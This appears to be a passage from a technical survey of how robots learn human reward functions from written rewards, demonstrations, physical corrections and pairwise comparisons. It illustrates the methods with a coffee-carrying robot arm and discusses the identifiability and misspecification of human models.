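Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many acts besides picking one of two paths can be treated as choices under the same rule, once the designer specifies the options the person could have taken and a translation from each option into robot motion. The translation is needed because the reward scores only trajectories and can't score a sentence or a push directly.

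Suppose someone hits the stop button as the mug nears their face. The robot can treat this as a choice between two trajectories, one where the arm stops there and holds still and one where it completes the planned path. It learns that this person probably preferred the first.

The four kinds of evidence that researchers have studied most closely fit the scheme like this:

| Evidence | What the person chose from | What the robot scores |
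|---|---|---|
| Written reward | Every reward the designer could have written | The behaviour it produces in the situations the designer had in mind |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path they showed |
| Correction | Every push they could have given | The planned path, bent by the push |
| Comparison | The two paths on offer | The path they picked |

The robot needs to consider the options a person didn't choose in order to interpret the one they did. Leaving the mug in the cabinet would satisfy the instruction "Keep the coffee away from the laptop", but a person who wanted that would have asked for it. The designer has to guess what the options were, since nobody lists every path a person could have demonstrated, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead the robot to a worse reward.

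The robot can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods, provided each act depends only on the person's reward and not on their other acts.

### What the designer had in mind

Booth and colleagues suggested treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, had already worked out a way to do that. They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour, as judged by the true reward, in the situations the designer is thinking about:

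P(written reward | θ) ∝ exp(β θ · Φ̃)

Here Φ̃ is the average feature totals of the behaviour that the written reward produces in those training situations, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards.

Suppose a designer tests the mug arm on a table with no laptop and writes a reward that ignores laptops. The mug spends zero time above a laptop in every test. The laptop's weight multiplies that zero, so it has no effect on the likelihood, and the robot's belief about laptops does not change. The robot therefore remains uncertain about whether to avoid laptops, whereas one that took the written reward literally would carry coffee over them.

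Turning the formula into a probability takes a lot of computation, because the program has to add up a term for every reward the designer might have written, and each term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One uses a random sample of rewards in place of the full set. The other finds the behaviour that the written reward produces in training and treats it as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, so a designer assumed to be more reliable counts as having given more demonstrations.

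The researchers tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland, where a simulated robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps also had lava in 5 per cent of their cells, and the written reward did not score lava sensibly. They measured how often the robot drove into the lava.

In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava but the designer had never thought about it. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test maps, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A reward based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, so the robot had no reason to trust one over the other and headed for the target that both recognised. In both versions, it hit lava less often than a robot that took the written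 reward literally.

The hardest versions had no label for lava. The robot received 50 raw measurements from each cell, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of target, dirt and grass. The method still helped the robot avoid lava, but it helped less when the designer had first trained a program to sort cells into the three familiar types, because that program could label lava as the target before the robot could account for any uncertainty about it.

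Lavaland is very different from a real kitchen. No human designers took part, and in the two simpler versions the researchers picked the written reward at random. But the lava problem is realistic, because nobody can test a home robot with every object it will meet.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Uncertainty about the reward helps only if the planner uses it. If the reward is linear in its weights, a robot that maximises expected return over its belief chooses the same plan as it would using only the mean weights, so its uncertainty has no effect on the plan.

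Suppose the mug can pass over the laptop in 4 seconds, one of them directly above it, or go around in 6 seconds. The robot holds four equally likely values for the laptop's weight: 0, 0, 0 and 6. The average is 1.5, which gives:

over the laptop: −4 − 1.5 = −5.5

around it: −6

The robot goes over the laptop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead score each path by its worst return under any sampled weight. The path over the laptop now scores −4 − 6 = −10 and the path around it still scores −6, so the robot goes around.

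Adding a constant to a reward never changes which path scores higher under it, but it can change which path has the better worst case, and so which path this rule picks. If the fourth reward were 10 higher for every path, going over the laptop would score 0 under it and going around would score 4. The worst scores would then come from the other three rewards, at −4 for going over and −6 for going around, and the robot would go over the laptop. The program therefore has to give all the sampled rewards a common zero.

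One option is to assign the starting position a value of zero under every reward function, which makes a very uncertain robot tend to stay put. Another is to assign zero to the average behaviour from training, which inclines the robot towards what it would have done in training. The second worked best in Lavaland, perhaps because the training and test maps were so similar.

The planner can also look for the worst case separately at each step. If one sampled reward penalises laptops and another penalises phones, a path over both is then penalised twice. This is more cautious, and it proved much more reliable in Lavaland, since a small sample may not contain a single reward that penalises every unfamiliar object. Such methods are called *risk-averse planning*. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes their aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the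 likely weights.

A cautious robot also misses good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. Under the worst-case rule, the robot in the mug example can only avoid what it is unsure about, but one question about laptops would resolve the uncertainty.

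### Learning from demonstrations

A person who can't write down a reward may still be able to demonstrate the task by carrying the mug or guiding the arm through the motion. Abbeel and Ng proposed searching for reward weights that make the robot's average feature totals match those of the demonstrations. If the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, matching totals give the same average return, even if the weights are wrong.

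Many different mixtures of paths can produce the same totals, however. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the mixture with the highest *entropy*, which means the most evenly spread one that still matches. It favours no path for any reason beyond the features. The result has a familiar form:

P(ξ | θ) = exp(θ · Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(θ · Φ(ξ′)), summed over every path ξ′

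Φ(ξ) stands for the feature totals along the path ξ. This is the noisy-choice formula with a rationality parameter of 1, reached without assuming anything about how people make mistakes. To find the most likely weights, the program repeats four steps:

1. Average the feature totals over the demonstrations.
2. Compute the average totals that the formula predicts with the current weights.
3. Change each weight in proportion to the demonstrated total minus the predicted one.
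4. Return to step 2 until the two match.

Suppose someone carries the mug ten times, taking the detour nine times and the short path once. The mug spends 2 seconds near them on the short path and none on the detour, so the average is 0.2 seconds. If the program starts at w = 1, the two paths score equally and the formula predicts an average of 1 second. This is higher than the observed average, so the program raises w until it settles at about 2.1, where the formula predicts the short path one time in ten.

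If the person took the detour all ten times, no finite weight would match, and w would keep rising. To prevent this, the program needs a starting assumption that very large weights are unlikely.

Step 2 would be infeasible if the program listed every path, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by using two sweeps. The first works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each action in each state, and the second works forwards from the start to find how often the person would visit each state. A robot arm's possible motions are continuous, so programs for arms use further approximations, such as fitting a simple curve to the returns of paths close to the demonstration.

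For their main experiment, Ziebart and colleagues collected more than 100,000 miles of location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. Their road map had over 300,000 segments, and they described each route with 22 features, including the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They learned one set of weights for all the drivers from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403.

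| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips predicted at least 90% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisy choice at each junction, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning searches for weights under which the demonstrated route beats every alternative by a margin. Such weights may not exist if the driver makes mistakes. All three learned models matched the drivers' routes better than the fastest route did, so the drivers evidently cared about more than time. The advantage of maximum entropy over the next best method was statistically significant but small.

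The method in the third row of the table applies the noisy-choice formula at each junction instead of to whole routes. Suppose two of three equally good routes begin on the same road. The junction method gives that road half the probability, so its two routes get a quarter each and the third gets a half. Maximum entropy gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues consider the junction method's unequal split a flaw, since equally good routes should be equally likely. But if drivers see the two routes that share a road as near-copies, the correction Bobu and colleagues later proposed gives almost the same probabilities as the junction method.

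### Learning from a push

A demonstration covers the whole task, while a push usually concerns one thing that is going wrong. Losey and colleagues turn the push into a path the person would have liked better. They bend the planned path in the direction of the push and keep its two ends fixed, so that nearby points move along with the point the person pushed. The robot then updates its weights:

new θ = old θ + α [Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)]

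The constant α sets how quickly the robot learns. The rule closely resembles the third step for demonstrations, with the bent path as the demonstration and the robot's own plan as the prediction. Losey and colleagues derive it by looking for weights that separate the returns of the two paths as far as possible while staying close to the starting weights. The robot keeps a single best estimate instead of a full belief, which makes the calculation fast enough to run while the arm is moving. After each update, the robot plans and follows a new path.

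Suppose the weight on closeness to the person starts at 0 and the weight on tilting the mug starts at −0.5. The person pushes the mug away, which lowers the total for closeness by 0.4 but accidentally raises the total for tilt by 0.1. With α = 0.5:

closeness: 0 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2

tilt: −0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.45

The robot has correctly learned to keep its distance, but it has also lowered its penalty for tilting. A second version of the method updates only the weight of the feature that changed the most, here closeness, so the penalty for tilting stays the same. In a simulation with clumsy pushes, the person had to correct the robot at 5.24 time steps on average with the first version and 3.56 with the second.

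When a person pushes the robot away from one obstacle, it also keeps farther from the next, because it learns a reward from the push and doesn't just keep the corrected path.

Losey and colleagues tested this on a real seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. In the first study, ten people pushed the arm to correct it when it tilted the cup, carried it too high or passed it over a laptop. One version of the robot learned from the pushes, and the other used ordinary impedance control. People pushed the learning robot with less force and for less time, and it stayed closer to the path they wanted.

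| Rating, from 1 to 7 (higher is better) | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little effort from me | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Was predictable | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The difference in the last row is small enough to be due to chance. One person said that after a hard push the robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode". A robot that revises its estimate of the task is harder to understand than one that keeps returning to its original motion, even when the revision is an improvement.

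In the second study, 12 people compared the two versions of the update. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, updating one feature at a time gave a more accurate reward. When only the height was wrong, it was better at leaving the angle unchanged but learned the height less accurately. In both tasks, it made fewer changes in the wrong direction and people felt they had less to undo, but they didn't push for less time or with less force.

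In both studies, the researchers chose the right path and showed it to participants beforehand. This made the results measurable, but the studies therefore tested whether people can communicate a preference they have just been shown, which may be easier than communicating a vague one of their own. Nearly all the participants had technical backgrounds.

Treating each push as separate evidence can also mislead the robot. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet patch on a table. The person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm away from the water also squeezes the bag, so a robot that considers this push alone infers that the person wants the bag squeezed. The person then corrects this by pushing the other arm.

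The method scores a person's whole sequence of pushes. For each candidate reward, it adds up the returns of the paths after each push, giving older paths less weight, and subtracts a penalty for the person's effort. It compares this total with the best that any sequence of the same length could have achieved. Finding that best sequence is slow, so the program does it in advance. People conveyed their objectives better to a robot using this method than to one that treated each push separately or one that used only the final path.

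### Choosing good questions

A comparison is the easiest kind of feedback for a person to give, because they only have to say which of two paths they like better. It is also the least informative, since the answer carries at most one *bit*, the information in a fair coin toss. The robot therefore has to choose its questions well.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, treat the possible weights as a region. Each answer favours the weights on one side of it, and the program designs each pair of trajectories so that the answer will narrow down the region as much as possible. Unlike in Shi and Knox's method, an answer only makes the losing weights less probable, so later answers can correct a mistake. In driving simulations, this method found the right reward faster than one that asked arbitrary questions or one that chose from a ready-made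 list.

The rule can favour a pointless question. The volume that an answer removes is the total probability lost when the robot multiplies by the likelihoods, before it rescales. In the mug example, "detour" removes 0.37 and "short path" would remove 0.63, so the question is guaranteed to remove at least 0.37. The program looks for the pair of paths with the largest guaranteed removal. If the two paths were identical, every weight would give each answer a probability of a half, and either answer would remove 0.5. That pair would score higher than the mug question, even though the answer would tell the robot nothing about the weights.

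Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, point out that questions chosen by volume can be very hard for people. A car that wants to know how fast to merge might ask whether someone prefers 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. They choose questions by *information gain* instead, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew the weights. For the mug question, with both values of w equally likely, this comes to:

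0.954 − 0.485 = 0.469 bits

For two identical paths, both terms are 1, so the gain is 0. The second term is large whenever the person would struggle to answer, so the program avoids hard questions as well as uninformative ones.

A robot can also ask people for their reasons, as in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), where people said which path they preferred and which feature was the reason. If someone says they prefer a detour because it avoids the laptop, the robot doesn't have to work out whether they chose it to keep the robot away from their face. With real users, these answers gave the robot more information sooner.

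In the most recent work, the robot asks about what earlier teaching missed. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues start with ten demonstrations and sort the features into three groups. The robot keeps what it learned about features the person handled consistently. It discards what it learned about features the person neglected, so that its questions focus on them. It assumes a weight near zero for features that a language model labels irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple.

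In simulation, this method beat ordinary question selection by 13 per cent after five questions, averaged over two tasks and many combinations of neglected features. If the robot wrongly decides that someone neglected a feature, it discards good evidence and starts at a disadvantage.

Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two coffee-carrying tasks. The robot learned a better reward when it started from the sorted features, and also when it told people which feature it was unsure about. Combining the two helped more than the sum of their separate effects. People found the questions easier when the robot named the feature, though some disliked this. One wanted to balance all the features, and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the named one.

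That complaint matches a problem in the simulations. When people attended to a single feature, the robot learned about it quickly, but its reward got worse after many questions because it had learned nothing about how to trade that feature off against the others.

### Which evidence to ask for

The four kinds of evidence differ in what they cost people, how much they convey and what can go wrong.

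| Evidence | Effort | Information | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward | Hard to write well, but often exists already | Much about expected situations, nothing about others | The robot meets something new |
| Demonstration | High, especially with a jointed arm | A whole path at once | The person can't move the arm as they would like |
| Correction | A push, but only when needed | Mostly about what went wrong | The robot has to make the mistake near someone first |
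| Comparison | Low | At most one bit | The robot may need many answers |

Merker and colleagues found that people who answered comparisons rated the physical demand at 3.8 on a standard workload scale, while people who physically guided a robot arm in an earlier study rated it at 31.7. The ratings came from two different groups of 12 people. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for guiding the arm, a difference that could be due to chance. Comparisons are clearly less physically demanding, but they may not take much less thought.

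A robot can choose between kinds of evidence the same way it chooses between questions, by estimating how much each would reduce its uncertainty and subtracting a penalty for the burden on the person. Jeon and colleagues tried this in simulation and found that demonstrations were best at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons later, for fine adjustments.

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, tested collecting demonstrations before asking questions, with 15 people and a Fetch robot arm. Bıyık and colleagues later proved that a robot learns most in this order, because it can aim its questions at what the demonstrations left unclear. In their studies, also with a Fetch arm, the robot learned more efficiently in this order than with the alternatives, and people preferred it. The robot also stops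 asking when the next answer would be worth less than the person's time.

This order assumes the person can demonstrate what they want. Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people want self-driving cars to drive more timidly than they themselves drive. Such a passenger would do better to skip the demonstrations, even if they drive well.

When a robot carries a mug of hot coffee, safety may matter more than efficient learning. To learn from a person's push, the robot first has to bring the coffee too close to someone. Comparisons avoid this if people judge simulated paths, as in the study by Merker and colleagues, who considered it unsafe to run arbitrary paths on a real arm. Filtering out the dangerous paths would have left the robot with no examples of what people reject. Corrections make more sense once the robot is roughly right and its remaining mistakes are harmless, such as carrying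 the mug a little too high.

How a person chooses to give feedback is also informative. Someone who hits the stop button when they could have nudged the arm probably thinks the robot's plan was very bad, and Jeon and colleagues show how to include this choice in the likelihood.

They also caution that letting a robot learn from its users takes control away from its designers. That is reasonable when a home robot is learning how high to carry a cup. For a car, they suggest that designers may need to fix some limits in advance. The same could apply to how fast a robot arm may move hot coffee near a face, whatever its user seems to prefer.

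## Why the inferred reward can be wrong

A robot can apply these inference methods correctly and still learn the wrong reward. The person's behaviour may fit several rewards equally well, or the robot may have a wrong model of how people choose. The person may also care about something that the robot doesn't measure or that their demonstrations barely showed.

### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

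If people always chose perfectly, no behaviour could rule out a reward of zero everywhere. The noisy-choice formula, however, predicts that someone with a zero reward chooses at random, and a person who takes the detour nine times in ten almost certainly isn't doing that.

But the formula can't determine the scale of the reward. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out that a smaller rationality parameter β can always offset a larger scale. Someone who minds both delay and hot coffee twice as much, but whose β is half as large, behaves exactly the same way.

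Getting the scale of the reward wrong is harmless when the robot plans for one person, because doubling every return doesn't change which path is best. It matters when the robot has to weigh that person's reward against someone else's.

Designers usually resolve this by fixing the reward's scale. Bobu and colleagues give every weight vector a length of 1, and the mug's reward fixes the weight on time at 1. With the scale fixed, a wrong guess about β changes the inferred weights. If someone takes the detour nine times in ten, the weight w on closeness is about 2.1 with β = 1, but about 1.5 with β = 2. Designers can avoid this problem by lengthening the detour until the person takes it half the time. The two paths then have equal reward, and since the short path spends 2 seconds near the person, w is half the number of extra seconds the detour takes, whatever β is.

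Potential-based shaping creates a less obvious ambiguity. It never changes the ranking of behaviours, so nobody can detect it from behaviour. Suppose the person sits on the right of the table, and their true reward subtracts 2 when the mug is beside them. If the potential is −2 beside the person and 0 elsewhere, shaping subtracts 2 when the arm sets off to the right and adds 2 back once the mug is beside the person, which cancels the original penalty. A robot could therefore learn a penalty for setting off to the right, and this penalty would predict the person's behaviour perfectly until the person changed seats.

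| What the robot learned to penalise | Person on the right: left route | Person on the right: right route | Person on the left: left route | Person on the left: right route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being beside the person | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Setting off to the right | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

With the person on the left, a robot following the second reward carries the coffee past their face. More demonstrations with the person in the original seat would not help. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proves a two-part bound on how badly a robot can do in a new environment. One part shrinks with more demonstrations, but the other remains because it comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but had no effect on behaviour in the old ones, such as the value of places nobody could reach.

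The solution is to observe the person in different environments. Villin and colleagues cite earlier results that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. A review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cites a 2022 proof that if the effects of actions differ enough between environments, the learned reward will work in new ones even if the robot hasn't fully identified the person's reward.

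Villin and colleagues let the robot choose which environment to watch an expert in next. It first cycles through the available environments, then picks whichever one should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. They tested this with simulated experts in sets of 100 random mazes, each with three goals of unknown value. A version that skipped the opening cycle did as well after 20 demonstrations as plain rotation did after 100. This version often picked mazes where walls blocked all the goals. The expert wandered evenly in these mazes, which showed that no ordinary square was worth more than another.

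These experts followed the robot's model exactly, and the robot knew their β. In another test, every environment revealed the same information, so choosing between them brought no benefit. For the mug arm, though, setting up a new environment takes very little effort, since the person only has to change chairs and carry the mug again. A designer can also check whether the ambiguity matters by planning in the new room with several of the rewards that fit the demonstrations. If they all lead to the same path, the designer doesn't need to know which one is right to plan in that room.

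### A wrong model of how people choose

The short-sighted person in the earlier example takes a mug by its body, which causes 1 unit of discomfort at first and 6 more when they twist their wrist at the shelf. Taking it by the handle would have caused 3 units and then 1.

Suppose the robot doesn't know whether twisting costs this person 6 or nothing, and gives each a probability of a half. If it assumes that people consider the whole task, with β = 1, the likelihoods of taking the body are:

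twisting costs 6: totals of 7 and 4, so P(body) = 1/(1 + e³) ≈ 0.05

twisting costs 0: totals of 1 and 4, so P(body) = 1/(1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.95

The probability the robot assigns to the truth falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and it will hand over mugs in ways that hurt the person's wrist. If it knew that the person was short-sighted, it would give the body a probability of 0.88 in both cases and learn nothing about twisting, which would be much better here.

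Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same pattern in simulations. They gave simulated people various biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead or overestimating their control over chance, and measured how much probability the robot gave to the true reward. Treating a biased person as noisily rational could leave the robot worse off than if it had kept its starting belief. In one small grid world, a short-sighted person went to a nearby reward because a larger one was too many steps away for them to consider. The robot concluded that the nearby reward couldn't be much smaller than the distant one.

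In many cases, the robot did better when it assumed the right type of bias than when it assumed noisy rationality, even if it got the strength of the bias wrong. When the simulated person was short-sighted, assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness also worked better than assuming noisy rationality.

A person's biases can even help a robot infer their reward, if the robot knows about those biases. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, watching a driver who planned 3 steps ahead removed about half of the robot's uncertainty, while watching one who planned 7 steps ahead removed almost none. The far-sighted driver merged between two cars regardless of the speed that driver preferred, whereas the short-sighted driver revealed their preference by driving off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. However, the robot was told how far ahead each driver planned, which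 nobody can look up for a real person.

More recent work uses more flexible models of people. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) models people as looking further ahead in some situations than in others. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that several earlier methods assume a person's policy stays fixed, and it instead infers rewards from someone who is still learning the task. A model of a learner seems to fit anyone guiding a robot arm for the first time better than a fixed policy does.

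### How much a small error matters

No model of a person will ever be exactly right, so it matters how much errors in the model affect the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a slightly wrong model can lead to either a slightly wrong reward or a disastrous one.

The error in a model of a person can be measured by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Even a very small error can lead the robot to infer a badly wrong reward. For any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a possible person who is as close to that model as you like and whose most likely actions are exactly the ones demonstrated, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward weights is more than half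 the largest possible.

In one example, a person picks a point on a line from 0 to 1, and the robot infers a parameter θ that is high for people who like high points. The person matches the robot's model with one exception: if their θ is close to 0, they greatly overrate a tiny interval around one point. If that point is 1 and they pick it, the robot infers that θ is close to 1 when it is really close to 0. The interval can be so narrow that it hardly affects the divergence between the person and the robot's model.

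A real person is unlikely to have a bias that happens to sit exactly on the actions in the robot's data. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that exclude such cases, and found two that are enough:

- Only one set of weights fits the demonstrations best.
- For every action, the logarithm of its probability, plotted against the weights, forms a single dome with a curvature of at least c. This must hold for both the real person and the model.

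Under these conditions:

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the divergence between the person and the model, averaged over the situations the person encounters. If a better model halves D, the limit on the error halves too.

The second condition roughly means that once raising a weight has made an action less likely, raising the weight further can't make the action likely again. Hong and colleagues show that this natural-sounding condition can fail even on a grid of nine squares, where going up is best if the weight is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

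The guarantee can be weak even when the conditions hold. For the noisy choice between the mug's two paths with β = 1, the curvature is 1 at w = 1 but only 0.07 at w = 3. If w could be as high as 3, c would be at most 0.07, and the limit on the error would be at least 28 times D. This is because people with w = 3 and w = 4 both take the detour nearly every time, so a tiny error in the model is enough for one weight to be mistaken for the other.

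In experiments with simulated people, a small divergence always came with a small error in the inferred reward. In three grid worlds, the people either underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction or cared too little about later rewards. In a lunar-lander game, where the robot had to infer the position of the landing pad, they misjudged the engines or were still learning to fly.

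Hong and colleagues also collected landings from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these landings, then moved the robot's model step by step from near-perfect flying towards the imitation. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the model got closer to the imitation.

This is decent evidence that better models of people help. But the imitation pooled all ten people, which would smooth out individual quirks, and the robot had only one number to infer. A small error in the weights can also cause a large error in behaviour, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, because some environments amplify small differences between rewards.

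In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate look for necessary and sufficient conditions that would specify exactly which errors each standard model of behaviour tolerates. The mug example shows why some errors are worse than others. If the robot is free to choose the scale of the reward, a wrong β only multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so the best path stays the same. But a wrong horizon can reverse the conclusion, as it did for the twisted wrist. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers both misspecification and the ambiguity that Hong and colleagues set aside with their first condition.

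### Options the person never had

A robot can also be wrong about which options someone was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

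Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in four grid worlds where a person had to reach a goal and avoid lava. They compared the robot's list of routes the person could have taken with the routes that were actually available. The loss in the table is how much less true return the robot got by using the wrong list instead of the right one, averaged over 24 cases per row.

| Robot's list of options | Could the person have taken the best option? | Average loss |
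|---|---|---|
| Leaves some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Includes extra ones | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | 0.00 |
| Includes extra ones | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the typical mistake did no harm. The first two rows mirror each other exactly because swapping the two lists turns one kind of mistake into the other.

In the last row, one case lost almost 25. In that row, the person can have only bad options, and the robot's list may leave out the even worse ones they rejected. Suppose both of the person's routes cross lava and they take the slightly better one. If the robot's list contains that route and several shorter ones with less lava that the person couldn't take, the person seems to have picked the worst route available. The robot then concludes that they enjoy lava and long walks, when they actually dislike both.

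Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a long list of options, since leaving out real ones is part of what makes the worst case possible. This is sensible, but a list that is too long can also cause errors, such as the peanut mistake, which belongs in the fourth row. If the person does something that isn't on the list, the robot can at least detect that its list is wrong and switch to some safe behaviour.

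The same problem could easily arise with a robot arm. Someone guiding a heavy arm may move a mug close to a laptop because they can't lift the arm over it. If the robot's model assumes the person could have lifted it over the laptop, the robot will infer that they don't mind the risk.

### When no weights fit

Suppose a person pushes the robot's arm because the mug is too close to their body, but the robot has no feature for that distance. The usual update still assigns probability only to rewards the robot can represent, so the robot will infer the wrong reward.

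Bobu and colleagues address this by having the robot infer β along with the weights. If no set of weights explains the push well, the robot's estimate of β falls, and the push changes its belief about the weights less.

Suppose a robot thinks the person is equally likely to care about keeping the mug away from the laptop, which is on the left, or about keeping the mug low. The person can push the robot's arm up, down, left or right. Pushing right scores 1 if they care about the laptop, and pushing down scores 1 if they care about height. They are sitting on the right and want the mug away from their body, so they push left. This happens to lower the arm a little, which scores 0.5 for height. Everything else scores 0. The table shows the probability the robot then assigns to height, first with β fixed at 3, then with β equally likely to be 0 or 3 at the start.

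| Pushes | β fixed | β inferred |
|---|---|---|
| One push left | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Two pushes left | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| One push down | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Two pushes down | 0.997 | 0.91 |

With β fixed, two pushes to the left make the robot almost certain that the person cares about height, but if the robot infers β, the second push doesn't make it any more confident. Inferring β also makes the robot slower to learn from someone who does care about height, though it catches up as their pushes keep fitting that preference.

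Bobu and colleagues illustrate the method with a seven-jointed robot arm that moves cups from a shelf to a table. The robot has features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, it inferred the right weights and the highest β. A real person's less steady demonstration gave the same weights with a lower β. When a perfect demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, which the robot had no feature for, the robot assigned almost equal probability to all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

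The robot still has to decide what to do about an input it can't explain. Bobu and colleagues suggest it could stop and ask, or dismiss the correction and carry on. Carrying on seems a bad choice for a robot holding hot coffee, because a push it can't explain may well mean someone is about to get burned.

The method also has a limit that better features won't remove. The more features the robot has, the more likely some set of weights will explain any given push. A missing feature then looks like ordinary clumsiness until the person has given many different corrections and no single set of weights can explain them all.

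### When a feature varies too much

Sometimes the robot has the right feature but the person's demonstrations say little about it. Someone who concentrates on keeping the cup upright may pass the laptop at 10 centimetres in one demonstration and 50 in the next. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own rationality parameter:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …)

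Here βᵢ is how much attention the person paid to feature i, and Φᵢ is that feature's total along the path ξ. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects behaviour, so this is the problem of scale again, one feature at a time. The robot can't tell someone who doesn't care about the laptop from someone who does but wasn't thinking about it. It can, however, find out which features to ask about:

1. Compute how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
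2. Compare this with simulated demonstrators, some of whom attend to the feature while others ignore it. The comparison is necessary because 10 centimetres may be a large variation for height but a small one for distance.
3. For every possible set of neglected features, work out how probable the observed variation would be, and pick the most probable set.
4. Name those features to the person and ask for new demonstrations.

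The number of possible feature sets doubles with each extra feature, from 16 for four features to 256 for eight. Merker and colleagues therefore first ask a language model which features a typical person would consider necessary, and remove the rest. This avoids many pointless questions, but it could remove a feature that matters only to this user.

In simulations with ten initial demonstrations, asking about the features the method picked out generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random ones. Ignoring a feature didn't always do harm, though. When the simulated person ignored the cup's height, their paths were already good because attending to the other three features happened to keep the cup low.

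Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm carrying a mug. The robot asked for new demonstrations in one of three ways: with no explanation, after acting out what it had learned so far, or after naming the neglected feature. The scores below range from 0 for the worst paths to 1 for the best.

| How the robot asked | Change in score | Workload, out of 100 | People who liked it best |
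|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Acted out what it had learned | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only naming the feature improved the reward. The improvement was small and depended on how the robot used the new demonstrations. After naming a feature, the robot gave it a high β in those demonstrations and gave the other features a low β. Without this adjustment, the score fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When all three conditions used the adjustment, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

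Most of the gain probably came from the robot having information about what people had been attending to, and less from better demonstrations. But it had this information only because it had told them what to attend to. People who watched the robot act out its mistakes often misjudged which feature was the problem.

Asking for more demonstrations makes more work for someone who has already struggled to give good ones. The October 2026 follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, instead uses the same diagnosis to choose which comparisons to ask the person to make. In simulation, this method's average advantage over ordinary question selection was still 11.3 per cent after ten questions. The largest advantage, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in a test where a simulated person teaching an arm to carry a utensil had neglected both the utensil's distance from the human and whether it pointed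 at them.

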